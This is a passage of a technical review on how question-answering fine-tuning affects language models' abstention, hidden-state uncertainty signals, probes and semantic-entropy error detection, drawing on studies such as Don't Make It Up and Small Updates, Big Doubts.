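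*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training improved confidence reports on new subjects, but the benefits did not carry over reliably from one kind of self-assessment to another unless the training included both. If training simply connected one general uncertainty signal to the model's output, one would expect the benefits to carry over more easily.

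Sixty updates are probably too few to learn a difficult distinction from scratch, so the quick recovery suggests that the fine-tuned model contained useful information about the questions. It does not show that the model had kept its ability to tell which questions it could answer. The right control is a model with the same pretraining that never learned to abstain, given the same HotpotQA training and then the same 60 updates. Speed would be evidence of a preserved ability only if Shi and colleagues' model recovered faster than this control, and the difference would measure how much had survived. None of these studies ran that comparison.

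### Training questions the model may have known

HotpotQA was not chosen for being unknown to the model, and Shi and colleagues do not describe sorting its questions by what the starting model could answer. After training, the model answered 30.65% of the HotpotQA test questions correctly, so it probably could not have answered many of the training questions either, though it could have answered others.

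Without a comparison run on known questions only, we can't tell how much unknown facts contributed to the loss of abstention. Every ordinary HotpotQA example gives an answer, so the model might have become less willing to decline because the training data contained no refusals.

The amount of training also matters, because in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments most of the harm came only as the model memorised the unknown facts. A probe that works after ordinary HotpotQA training might fail later, when the model has learned to state thousands of facts it did not know before. Shi and colleagues' results cannot rule this out. In another experiment, which trained a model on invented records, the representations of known and unknown questions merged in the final layer.

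## Fine-tuning on invented records: known and unknown questions merge in the final layer

William Shen, Xinchi Qiu, Nicola Cancedda and Nicholas Lane fine-tuned chat models on data that, unlike HotpotQA, contains only facts no model could have learned beforehand. In *Don't Make It Up* (2025), they report that the models stopped declining questions about things they had never seen. In the team's plots of the final layer's hidden states, known and unknown questions formed separate groups before training and overlapped afterwards.

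The overlap is weaker evidence of a changed belief than it looks, because the final layer feeds straight into the output and the plots keep only two dimensions of each hidden state. The study is still important here because its models learned the unknown facts almost perfectly, and an internal signal should be most at risk at that stage of training.

### Companies and authors that do not exist

The researchers started with Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which both decline some questions, and fine-tuned them on three datasets. PISTOL has 20 contracts between invented companies, with 20 questions about each. TOFU has 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. The third dataset covers real news from after both models' training data ended, such as whom the American envoy Steve Witkoff met in Moscow on April 11, 2025.

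PISTOL's company names are random strings. When the researchers asked the starting Llama model for the address of Wnzatj SAS in its contract with Jzrcws SA, the reply was an apology and a note that the companies appeared to be fictional. The model also declined the question about Witkoff, although its reply identified Witkoff as a real estate developer. That reply is a counterexample to the idea that models decline only when a name is unfamiliar, though it is a single case.

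The most important test uses contracts that were not in the training data. One question asked for the delivery address in a contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd. The starting model said that it had no access to the contract and asked for more details. After full fine-tuning on other PISTOL contracts, it answered "953 Aupudl Street". Abstention on questions outside the training data fell as low as 0.000 after full fine-tuning.

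The invented address has the same form as taught addresses such as 941 Tncnje Way. The model had evidently learned what an answer to this kind of question looks like, and it produced one for a company it knew nothing about. This fits the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues described.

The same group had already seen this behaviour in a study of how to remove facts from models. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on some PISTOL contracts and left others out. When asked for the effective date of a contract it had never seen, the model gave a precise but wrong date. They also observed that models are much better at expressing a lack of knowledge before this kind of fine-tuning than after it.

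An early version of the study scored abstention by using sentence embeddings to compare each reply with a list of typical admissions of ignorance, and took the highest similarity as the score. A later version added ratings by 20 people, who accepted a reply only if it clearly admitted not knowing and referred to what the question had asked. The second condition excludes a bare "I don't know", so a low score need not mean that the model always invented an answer, although the example replies from full fine-tuning are clearly invented.

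### What the plots show

To examine the models' internals, the researchers used two further sets of questions. One covers well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The other, which they call unverifiable, contains just under 200 questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP". The researchers checked that the starting models could answer the first set and responded to the second that they didn't know.

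They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question and reduced it to two numbers with principal component analysis. This method finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the hidden states of the unverifiable questions and $\mu$ their mean. The covariance matrix is

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

and the first component $v_1$ is the unit vector that makes $v^\top Cv$ as large as possible. The second, $v_2$, does the same among the directions at right angles to $v_1$. Each question, known or unknown, then appears in the plot at

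$$\big(v_1\cdot(h-\mu),\;v_2\cdot(h-\mu)\big)$$

In the final layer of the starting model, known and unknown questions occupied different regions of this plot, but the regions merged after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers call this activation displacement and say it causes the model to lose ignorance awareness, their term for the ability to express uncertainty faithfully.

The appendix plots the same projection after every layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, for the starting model and for versions fine-tuned on PISTOL by different methods. The plots show where the two groups lie relative to each other, but they don't measure how well the groups separate at any layer and cannot replace a probe tested on new questions.

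### What two components can miss

The components come from the unverifiable questions alone. They show how those questions differ from one another, perhaps because some ask about animals and others about laws. The calculation isn't designed to separate known from unknown questions. These two groups separated in the starting model because the difference between them happened to be large along directions in which the unverifiable questions also varied.

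Take an invented case with three directions. Both groups of questions have a standard deviation of 10 along the first direction, 8 along the second and 1 along the third. Their averages are the same in the first two directions and 4 apart in the third. The analysis picks the first two, so the groups lie exactly on top of each other in the plot. If the values follow normal distributions, a probe that reads the third direction has an AUROC of

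$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}\right)\approx0.998$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two groups can therefore overlap completely in the plot even though a linear probe tells them apart almost perfectly. Now suppose that the averages had also been 30 apart along the first direction before training. The plot would have shown two clear groups, and fine-tuning could have merged them by removing that one difference while leaving the third direction alone.

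A hidden state in Llama3-8B has 4,096 dimensions and the plot shows only two, so known and unknown questions could still differ in ways the plot does not show. The axes may also change between plots. The captions describe the components as computed from the unverifiable questions after each block, for both the starting model and the fine-tuned ones. If the researchers recomputed the components for each model, the plots before and after training do not show the same two directions.

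Work on a closely related model suggests that a single direction does not fully capture abstention. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan compared how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct internally represents refusing harmful requests and declining questions it cannot answer. A linear probe identified the second kind of abstention with an accuracy of 1.00, but removing the single direction between the group averages barely changed how often the model abstained. The model evidently carries the information in other ways too, so a plot of one or two directions could miss it.

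Low-dimensional plots can still be informative at the right layer. The post *Abstention geometry*, which found near-perfect probes for answerability in a model that rarely declined to answer, also plotted two components at the layer where its probe worked best. Answerable and unanswerable questions separated much more cleanly than correct abstentions did from everything else. A linear probe for correct abstention reached at most 74.1% balanced accuracy, far below the probe for answerability. The two components showed a distinction that was mostly absent from the model's replies, although the questions came from SelfAware, where the wording reveals much of that distinction.

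Wording is also a problem for the invented records, because "RYFUNOP" almost never occurs in ordinary text, while *Romeo and Juliet* occurs often. The starting model's two groups could have separated because one contained strange tokens. Training on hundreds of questions about companies like Wnzatj SAS would make such strings less strange to the model, which could bring the groups closer together without changing how the model represents what it knows. Questions about recent news would make a better comparison, because their names and wording are ordinary.

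### The last step before the output

The larger difficulty is the choice of layer. The final layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first word of the reply. The starting model opens its replies to unknown questions with phrases such as "I apologize" and "I'm not aware", and opens its replies to known questions differently. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.99 in one case and 0.01 in the other, the log-odds differ by $2\ln 99$, or about 9.2, and the final hidden states have to differ enough to produce that gap.

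Fine-tuning on PISTOL teaches the model to reply with a date, a number or an address. Once it does this for every question, the large difference between "about to apologise" and "about to answer" disappears from the final layer. Known and unknown questions would then merge there even if an earlier layer still encoded that Kbyymf SA is unknown. A change in how the model responds would therefore explain the merger as well as a change in what it believes.

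Shen and colleagues' work on removing facts provides a direct test of what the region of unverifiable questions does. For a set of facts to remove, they computed the vector

$$r=\bar a_{\text{ref}}-\bar a_{\text{forget}}$$

where $\bar a_{\text{ref}}$ is the average activation on a reference set of questions and $\bar a_{\text{forget}}$ is the average on questions about the facts. They then retrained one weight matrix so that the model's activations on those facts moved by $r$, while its activations on other questions stayed where they were. With the unverifiable questions as the reference set, Llama 2 7B stopped giving the answers to well-known questions that it had previously answered, and it declined instead. Its score for overlap with the correct answers was 0.000 on the removed facts and 0.986 on the others.

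So activations in this region make a model decline. But the method worked just as well when the reference set consisted of harmful requests, with scores of 0.000 and 0.981. Harmful requests don't test whether the model knows a fact, but the model declines the prompts in both reference sets, which suggests that the region has more to do with declining than with not knowing. If so, a model whose unknown questions have left that region has lost its tendency to decline, but it is still unclear whether it has lost anything else.

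Separation at earlier layers can also reflect the reply the model is about to give. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the doubt a model expresses in words, separately from the disagreement among its sampled answers. For three chat models, they took the questions that drew the most and least hesitant replies and projected the last-token hidden states onto two components. The two groups separated from the middle layers on. Adding the vector between the groups' averages to the hidden states made replies more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive.

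The doubt a model expressed often did not match how much its sampled answers disagreed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on questions from web searches and only 0.05 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. The last figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because a model that declines every time produces samples that all agree, so it appears certain. Even so, Ji and colleagues show that hidden states contain a strong direction for how uncertain an answer will sound, which need not match how consistent the model's answers are. If known and unknown questions merged in a plot of the middle layers after fine-tuning, the loss of that direction could be the reason.

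Signals about whether an answer will be right also tend to appear before the final layer. *No answer needed* reports that linear probes on middle-layer activations can predict correctness before the model writes anything, and that the direction they find correlates with "I don't know" replies in models that give them. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) followed matched right and wrong continuations through every layer of several models, on the grounds that one layer cannot show how the distinction between them emerges and resolves. The final layer is a particularly poor place to measure alone, because by then the model needs only the information that helps it choose the next token.

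Even without fine-tuning on unknown facts, models can answer questions that they internally represent as impossible. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* tested instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on problems with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. A single linear direction separated these from solvable problems, but the models often answered anyway. The paper attributes this to a failure to connect recognition to the refusal mechanism. The result shows that models across a wide range of sizes can answer confidently while keeping an internal distinction between solvable and impossible problems, although it concerns impossible calculations rather than missing facts.

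### A bound that holds on either reading

The study of invented records also gives a mathematical argument for looking at the final layer. The argument sets an upper bound on how much a model's abstention can change, based on how far its final-layer states move. A simple version that covers only the first token of a reply shows how such a bound works.

Let $A$ be the set of tokens that open an abstention, and let $a$ be their total probability. If the logits are $z_k$ and the probabilities $p_k$, then

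$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial z_k}=p_k\,\big(\mathbf 1[k\in A]-a\big)$$

The absolute values of these derivatives add up to $2a(1-a)$, which is never more than one half. So if no logit changes by more than $m$, the probability of abstaining changes by at most $m/2$. Each logit is a product $u_k\cdot h$ of a fixed output vector $u_k$ and the final hidden state $h$ (after the model has normalised it). Moving the state from $h$ to $h'$ therefore gives

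$$|a'-a|\le\tfrac12\,\max_k\lVert u_k\rVert\,\lVert h'-h\rVert$$

For $a$ to fall from 0.95 to zero, at least one logit must change by 1.9 or more. The hidden state has to move far enough to cause that, except to the extent that full fine-tuning changes the reply by adjusting the output vectors. Those vectors probably moved little at this study's low learning rate.

The bound is correct, but it can't tell the two readings apart. Call a large displacement of the final layer $D$. By Bayes' rule, observing $D$ changes the odds of a changed belief against a changed policy by the factor

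$$\frac{P(D\mid\text{belief})}{P(D\mid\text{policy})}$$

Abstention fell to almost zero in both cases, so the bound makes $D$ practically certain in each. The factor is therefore about 1, and the odds don't change. A model that still represented every unknown question as unknown, but had learned to answer anyway, would show the same displacement.

The bound also works in only one direction, since a large change in abstention requires a large displacement, but a large displacement can have other causes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on narrow subjects and found strong, consistent shifts in the activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. The shifts were clear enough to reveal what the training had been about. Four hundred questions about invented contracts are a very narrow subject, so training on them would probably cause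 a similar shift whether or not the model's knowledge signal had changed.

None of this rules out a changed belief. The models trained on invented records learned their facts almost perfectly, so by the end a blind guess no longer lowered the loss, and nothing rewarded them for treating unfamiliar questions as a separate group. They had also learned to recall addresses and dates for companies with random names. A feature that marked such names as unknown might therefore have weakened for all of these companies, whether or not they appeared in training, and that would be a changed belief in the operational sense.

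The middle layers still need to be tested with a probe trained on the starting model and applied to untaught contracts after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues tested transferred probes, but on false premises and after HotpotQA training. The comparison also needs a model fine-tuned on known facts in the same terse format. If known and unknown questions also merged in that model's final layer, the answer format would be enough to explain the merging.

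### Keeping the starting model's replies for other names

The remedy proposed in *Don’t Make It Up*, called SEAT, combines two changes to fine-tuning. The first is sparse tuning, which updates only some of the weights. With learning rate $\eta$, a step becomes

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,M\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where the mask $M$ has a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each frozen one. The researchers prove that the hidden state at layer $\ell$ then moves by at most $\eta L_\ell\lVert M\nabla_\theta L\rVert$ in a step, for a constant $L_\ell$ that depends on the model. Masking cannot make the gradient longer, so at the same learning rate this limit is never looser than the limit for ordinary fine-tuning.

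But the sparse runs used a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, twice as high for Llama and three times as high for Qwen. If the gradient is spread evenly across the weights and the mask keeps a share $s$ of them, the gradient's length is multiplied by $\sqrt s$. The limit is then tighter for sparse tuning only if $s$ is below one quarter for Llama and below one ninth for Qwen. Sparse tuning may well reduce the displacement, but the proof alone doesn't establish that it did so in these runs.

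The second change addresses the spread from taught names to similar ones. The researchers copy training questions, replace the names with random ones, and penalise the fine-tuned model for giving different replies to these copies than the starting model gives. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SEAT}}=L_{\text{SFT}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

with $\gamma=1$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output distributions on the altered questions, which is zero if the distributions are identical. For example, the model learns the address of Wnzatj SAS from an ordinary training question. On a copy with a different company name, the penalty holds it to the starting model's reply, which is an apology.

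The researchers point out that SEAT needs no abstention data. Nobody has to write refusals, because the starting model produces them whenever it declines an altered question. In effect, the second part of the loss trains the model to keep abstaining on questions that look just like the taught ones.

SEAT raised the human-rated abstention score by 18% to 101% in relative terms over the strongest alternative, depending on the model and dataset, while the models still learned almost all of the new facts. The alternatives included LoRA, two methods that train on examples of declining, and one that protects the weights that matter for abstention. LoRA therefore also scored well below SEAT, even though it trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning does.

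Removing each part of SEAT in turn showed that both are essential. Sparse tuning can fail on its own. When asked about Kbyymf SA, the model tuned this way gave the delivery address as "34, Rue Pasteur" in Brussels, whereas with both parts it replied that it had no information about the contract.

Some of the ratings seem too lenient. When asked who would decide the shipping method under a contract it had not been taught, the SEAT model wrote several paragraphs about standard business practice and described Kbyymf SA as the seller, which it could not have known. The raters counted this as admitting ignorance, although they had been instructed to reject speculation, and the researchers present it as a case that automatic matching had missed. It is unclear from one example how often this happened, but the gap between SEAT and full fine-tuning is too large for such cases to explain most of it.

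The Llama model kept its ordinary knowledge under SEAT. After training on PISTOL, its score rose from 0.510 to 0.576 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.640 on MMLU. Its score on mathematical word problems fell slightly, from 0.763 to 0.743. A model can therefore learn a few hundred new facts and continue to decline similar questions without broadly losing what it knew, at least with this amount of data.

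### How far the habit spreads

Ordinary fine-tuning data does not establish whether answers in the style of "953 Aupudl Street" belong only to the 20 taught contracts or to any question about a contract, since both rules fit the training examples equally well. SEAT's altered questions rule out the second, because a model that answers them all no longer minimises the loss. SEAT works without changing the taught facts, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning harms abstention partly by leaving the boundary between taught and untaught names undefined. The same boundary may matter for stored facts, where similar names can interfere with each other.

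The model can draw that boundary in more than one way. It may keep its original signal for unknown questions and make exceptions for the taught companies, or it may memorise the taught names and reply with an apology to every other random string. Either would produce the right reply about Kbyymf SA. But the second only requires the model to recognise 20 contracts, and it would not help with a question about a real person whose name the model recognises but about whom it lacks the relevant detail.

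PISTOL cannot distinguish these, because its altered training questions and untaught test questions both put new random names into familiar sentences about contracts. The news questions are a harder test in principle, since an untaught event can involve a person who also appears in a taught one. A model that had learned only to recognise names would answer a question about Witkoff's untaught meetings as confidently as a question about the taught meeting in Moscow.

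SEAT also separates known from unknown questions more cleanly in its projections than ordinary fine-tuning does, which the researchers treat as support for their account of the damage. But the penalty keeps the model's output on altered questions close to the starting model's, and a model that apologises in reply to some questions and answers others must have different final-layer states for the two groups. The cleaner separation therefore follows from restoring the apologies, and the merger could likewise follow from losing them.

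## Question-answering fine-tuning in three models: outputs and hidden states compared

*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that built FalseQA) measured how well the hidden states and outputs of the same models separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas the plots of invented records did not measure how well hidden states separate one kind of question from another. After ordinary question-answering fine-tuning, the models almost stopped declining questions, but their output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Linear probes on their hidden states did worse on one dataset and better on another.

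This looks contradictory because a model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning changed the form of the answers, which affects both measurements.

### One pass of training

Hu and colleagues took instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B and fine-tuned each on three datasets. The models answered TriviaQA's trivia questions and NQ-Open's real Google queries from memory. SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer, so it tests reading more than stored knowledge.

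Training lasted one epoch and used LoRA or one of two variants, DoRA and PiSSA. DoRA adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. PiSSA initializes the small trainable matrices with the main components of the original weights instead of random values. The team also ran full fine-tuning once for each model and dataset, but does not report refusals or probe results for those runs.

GPT-5-mini graded the answers against reference answers, and its grades matched the majority of five human graders on 99 of 100 answers. Fine-tuning with LoRA and its variants raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points on NQ-Open and by 2.6 to 6.1 on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, the starting models declined to answer 3.8% to 5.9% of the questions, while every fine-tuned version declined less than 0.4%.

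The starting Llama model rarely abstained, so fine-tuning could not reduce its abstention by much. The reported error rates imply that about half of its answers on NQ-Open were wrong, which means it declined only a small share of the questions it could not answer.

### Semantic entropy

Hu and colleagues scored the answers with seven detectors that need only the model's output. Two use the probability of the answer, either for the whole sequence or averaged over its length, and two use the entropy of the tokens. The other three sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and measure how much they agree.

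The best known of these agreement measures is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Ordinary entropy treats "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers, so a model that is sure of the fact can look unsure. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If the samples fall into $M$ groups, and group $i$ holds a share $q_i$ of their total probability, the semantic entropy is

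$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M}q_i\log q_i$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times where Benedict is, and answers Texas five times, Louisiana three times and New Mexico twice. If each answer has equal weight, the semantic entropy is about 1.03. If the model answers Texas all ten times, in whatever wording, the entropy is zero, even though Texas is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit the method to arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, and say that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

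### Better outputs, mixed probes

The probe was a logistic regression that classified answers as right or wrong from the hidden state at the answer's second-to-last token. Hu and colleagues retrained it for every fine-tuned model and chose the best layer each time. The table gives the AUROC before fine-tuning and the range across LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA afterwards.

| Dataset and model | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
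|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Llama | 0.698 → 0.759–0.777 | 0.701 → 0.740–0.759 | 0.753 → 0.706–0.744 |
| NQ-Open, Qwen | 0.719 → 0.782–0.795 | 0.767 → 0.772–0.778 | 0.760 → 0.727–0.752 |
| NQ-Open, Mistral | 0.679 → 0.783–0.789 | 0.705 → 0.768–0.771 | 0.775 → 0.723–0.728 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.815 → 0.866–0.888 | 0.815 → 0.853–0.869 | 0.809 → 0.850–0.864 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.813 → 0.894–0.897 | 0.832 → 0.869–0.871 | 0.856 → 0.865–0.868 |
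| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.757 → 0.864–0.873 | 0.787 → 0.879–0.889 | 0.867 → 0.867–0.868 |
| SQuAD, Llama | 0.697 → 0.697–0.735 | 0.715 → 0.728–0.805 | 0.710 → 0.717–0.779 |
| SQuAD, Qwen | 0.668 → 0.744–0.760 | 0.667 → 0.753–0.796 | 0.736 → 0.737–0.746 |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 0.703 → 0.725–0.735 | 0.683 → 0.744–0.761 | 0.781 → 0.745–0.760 |

Sequence probability and semantic entropy became better indicators of errors in almost every case, and full fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Token entropy was less consistent. For Qwen on NQ-Open, average entropy per token became a worse indicator, with its AUROC falling from 0.723 to between 0.680 and 0.687.

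On NQ-Open, the probe's score fell in all three models with all three methods, though some of the drops could be sampling error. With 1,805 test answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.011, and the difference between two independent AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.016. Mistral's drop of roughly 0.05 is clearly larger than that, but the smallest drops in Llama and Qwen, about 0.01, are not. On TriviaQA, only Llama's probe improved noticeably.

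### How the form of an answer affects its score

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains in the output scores to less variety in answer format. To see how this could work, suppose a model gives a right answer to one question with 90% confidence and a wrong answer to another with 50% confidence. If it puts the right answer in a full sentence whose wording has a probability of 0.3, the whole sequence has a probability of $0.9\times0.3=0.27$. If it gives the wrong answer as a bare name, the sequence probability stays at 0.50. Sequence probability then ranks the wrong answer above the right one. Fine-tuning the model to answer every question with a bare name corrects the order without adding any information about either fact.

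Answer format can also distort semantic entropy, because the method groups answers by meaning imperfectly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The method put the year and the full date in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. This error would not have occurred if the model had given only the year in every sample.

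Hu and colleagues measured variety in Llama's answers by the standard deviation of their length. Fine-tuning reduced it from 5.0 tokens to about 1.8 on NQ-Open and from 4.3 to about 1.6 on TriviaQA. They then tried to produce the short format without training by putting solved examples with short answers in the starting model's prompt. This halved the spread of lengths on SQuAD, where the agreement-based detectors improved. It did not reduce the spread on NQ-Open or TriviaQA, and the detectors did not improve there. The team concludes that the detectors' gains follow the drop in variety rather than shorter answers as such, and that only training produces that drop on questions answered from memory.

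The control is weaker than this suggests because the prompt did not reproduce the format it was meant to test. On NQ-Open, the examples shortened the average answer only from 11.9 tokens to 10.9, and the spread rose from 5.0 to 9.0. A better control would trim every answer from both the starting and the fine-tuned model to the bare name or date before scoring it.

Answer length is also a rough measure. The reported spread in length is across answers to different questions, whereas semantic entropy depends on variation among answers to the same question. Changes in the spread don't closely predict the gains either. On TriviaQA, the spread fell by more than 60% in Llama, but the degree of uncertainty, one of the three agreement measures, had an average AUROC of 0.863 both before and after fine-tuning. The team measured lengths only in Llama, though many of the largest gains came in Mistral.

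Less variety is not always helpful, because semantic entropy relies on disagreement about the answer itself. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, look for ways of fine-tuning that make errors easier to detect, and their title suggests that they aim for more diversity. The two approaches are compatible if training removes variation in wording but keeps variation in meaning where the model does not know the answer.

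Format is still the most plausible explanation for a good part of the gains. Hu and colleagues say their data do not establish better calibration or greater "uncertainty awareness", and the mixed probe results support that caution.

### Why a probe can get worse while the outputs get better

Before fine-tuning, the probe on Mistral's hidden states separated right from wrong answers on NQ-Open much better than sequence probability did (0.775 against 0.679). After fine-tuning, sequence probability did better (about 0.786 against 0.726), and its score was also higher than the probe's had been before fine-tuning. The drop in the probe's score therefore does not mean that the model had lost the information. Sequence probability depends on the hidden states at every token of the answer, while the probe used only one token.

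That token's position in the answer also differs before and after training. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detection before the model generates an answer from detection at the second-to-last token, after the model has processed the answer. Hu and colleagues used the second-to-last token. It usually came near the end of a phrase or sentence in the starting Llama model, whose NQ-Open answers averaged 12 tokens, but it may have fallen in the middle of a name in the fine-tuned versions, whose answers averaged about five. A probe at the end of the question would have avoided this problem.

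Changes in format can affect probes even when the weights stay the same. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write one sentence of reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. The models' accuracy did not fall, but probes generally separated right from wrong answers less well than when the models answered directly. A drop of a few points in probe performance after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of damage to an internal signal.

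There is other evidence that the signal is spread widely and can be found outside the hidden states at one token. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, trained a probe on how concentrated each attention head's attention was, averaged over the whole answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.835 on TriviaQA in the same Llama model that Hu and colleagues started with. In a separate test, removing the 50 most influential heads did not lower the score.

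### What the comparison leaves open

Hu and colleagues did not sort their training questions by what the starting models knew. Judging by the models' error rates, NQ-Open contained many unknown facts, but it also contained many known ones, and Wang and colleagues found that the two kinds of data have opposite effects on calibration. Hu and colleagues also trained for a single epoch, whereas most of the harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments came only with much longer training. Hu and colleagues' results therefore describe light fine-tuning on a mixture of known and unknown facts, when the models had probably learned few of the unknown ones.

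The labels also change with the model, because each model's answers are graded separately. A question that Llama got wrong before training and right afterwards moves from one class to the other. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose by up to 6 points, and if the errors that disappeared were the hardest to detect, the AUROC would have risen without any change in the signal. Using a fixed set of questions, labelled by whether the starting model knew the answer, would remove this problem.

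Refusals complicate the comparison further, because Hu and colleagues left them out of the scoring. The starting Llama model declined 106 NQ-Open questions. Its fine-tuned versions answered nearly all of them, probably often wrongly and with low probability, which adds easy errors to the test. Suppose that about 850 of the starting model's 1,699 other answers were wrong. Adding 106 errors that all rank below every right answer would raise the AUROC for sequence probability from 0.698 to

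$$\frac{850\times0.698+106\times1}{956}\approx0.73$$

The average after fine-tuning was 0.766, so newly answered questions could explain at most about half of the gain. Mistral declined fewer questions and improved more, so newly answered questions would explain much less of its gain.

Those 106 questions are also the most useful for finding out what happened to abstention. Low probabilities for the fine-tuned model's new answers to them would clearly point to a changed output policy, while probabilities as high as those of its right answers would make a changed belief more likely. Hu and colleagues do not report the scores for these questions separately.

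The gains in AUROC don't show that the models became less overconfident. The team also reports a "danger ratio", the share of wrong answers that fall on the confident side of a threshold. In Llama on NQ-Open, this ratio fell by up to 5 points from 34.7%. But the threshold is each model's own median score, so half of all answers count as confident whatever their actual probabilities. Fine-tuning could raise every probability close to 1 without changing the ratio, as long as the answers stayed in the same order.

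Wang and colleagues' results show that ranking and calibration can differ widely. In their model trained on known questions, confidence averaged above 85% on both right and wrong answers, yet the AUROC was 0.77. General post-training can also improve accuracy while harming calibration. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average across six models and raised the ECE by 13.1%. Hu and colleagues' better rankings could easily have come with worse overconfidence, and checking this would require measuring calibration directly.

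### Recall and truth

All of these scores are meant to separate right answers from wrong ones. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states instead mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge about the subject of the question. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model can use that association to answer correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, or wrongly that he was born there. Both answers come from the same kind of recall, so the hidden states may look much the same. The states look different when a model invents a birthplace for an obscure person called Brenda Johnston, because it has nothing to recall.

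Cheang and colleagues tested this on more than 12,000 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, using pretrained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They divided the errors by blocking the model's attention to the person's name and measuring how much the output changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. They then tested how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

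| Score | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probability of the answer detected associated errors no better than chance. The popularity of the subject, which is measured without using the model, did about as well as probability on both kinds of error. Much of what looks like a model's awareness of its own ignorance may therefore be sensitivity to how familiar a name is, as the experiments on rare names suggested.

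One objection is that associated errors are defined as those that depend on the name at least as strongly as a typical correct answer does, so they were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but point to a separate test in which altering the hidden states at the name and at the last token affected associated errors about as much as correct answers. The probe's 0.69 is also well above chance, so the states contain some information about truth beyond recall.

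Only 16% of Llama's errors overall were associated, but the share was about 29% for the most popular subjects and about 1% for the least popular. A probe tested on obscure names will therefore look more reliable than it would be on the people users mostly ask about.

Both kinds of error can occur on questions that count as unknown in fine-tuning, since the model may never give the right answer in either case. A signal of missing recall would mark Brenda Johnston's birthplace as unknown and Obama's as known. If a fine-tuned model's signal also marks Obama's birthplace as known, it may be repeating a mistake that the starting model's signal already made. This would count as a changed belief only if the signal had marked Obama's birthplace as unknown before training.

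A change in the mix of errors could also lower a probe's score, because the AUROC over two kinds of error is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each. For Mistral, Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. At those scores, the AUROC would fall from 0.775 to 0.726 only if associated errors grew from half of all errors to two thirds. That is a large shift for one epoch of training, given that only 14% of Mistral's errors in their data were associated. The mix of errors is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop on NQ-Open.

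Abstention training also works less well on associated errors than on unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it got right. The model then refused 82% of new questions that drew unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that drew associated errors. It also wrongly refused 29.5% of questions it could answer. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for such questions only to 33%. A model can hardly learn to refuse these questions if its internal states barely distinguish them from the ones it answers correctly.

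### Probes on new datasets

Hu and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset. Srey and colleagues examined how probes perform on datasets they weren't trained on, using seven benchmarks with short-answer, yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. They compared 19 ways of summarising a model's internal state. The same-dataset figures are averages over five models, and the cross-dataset figures are for Qwen3 8B.

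| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
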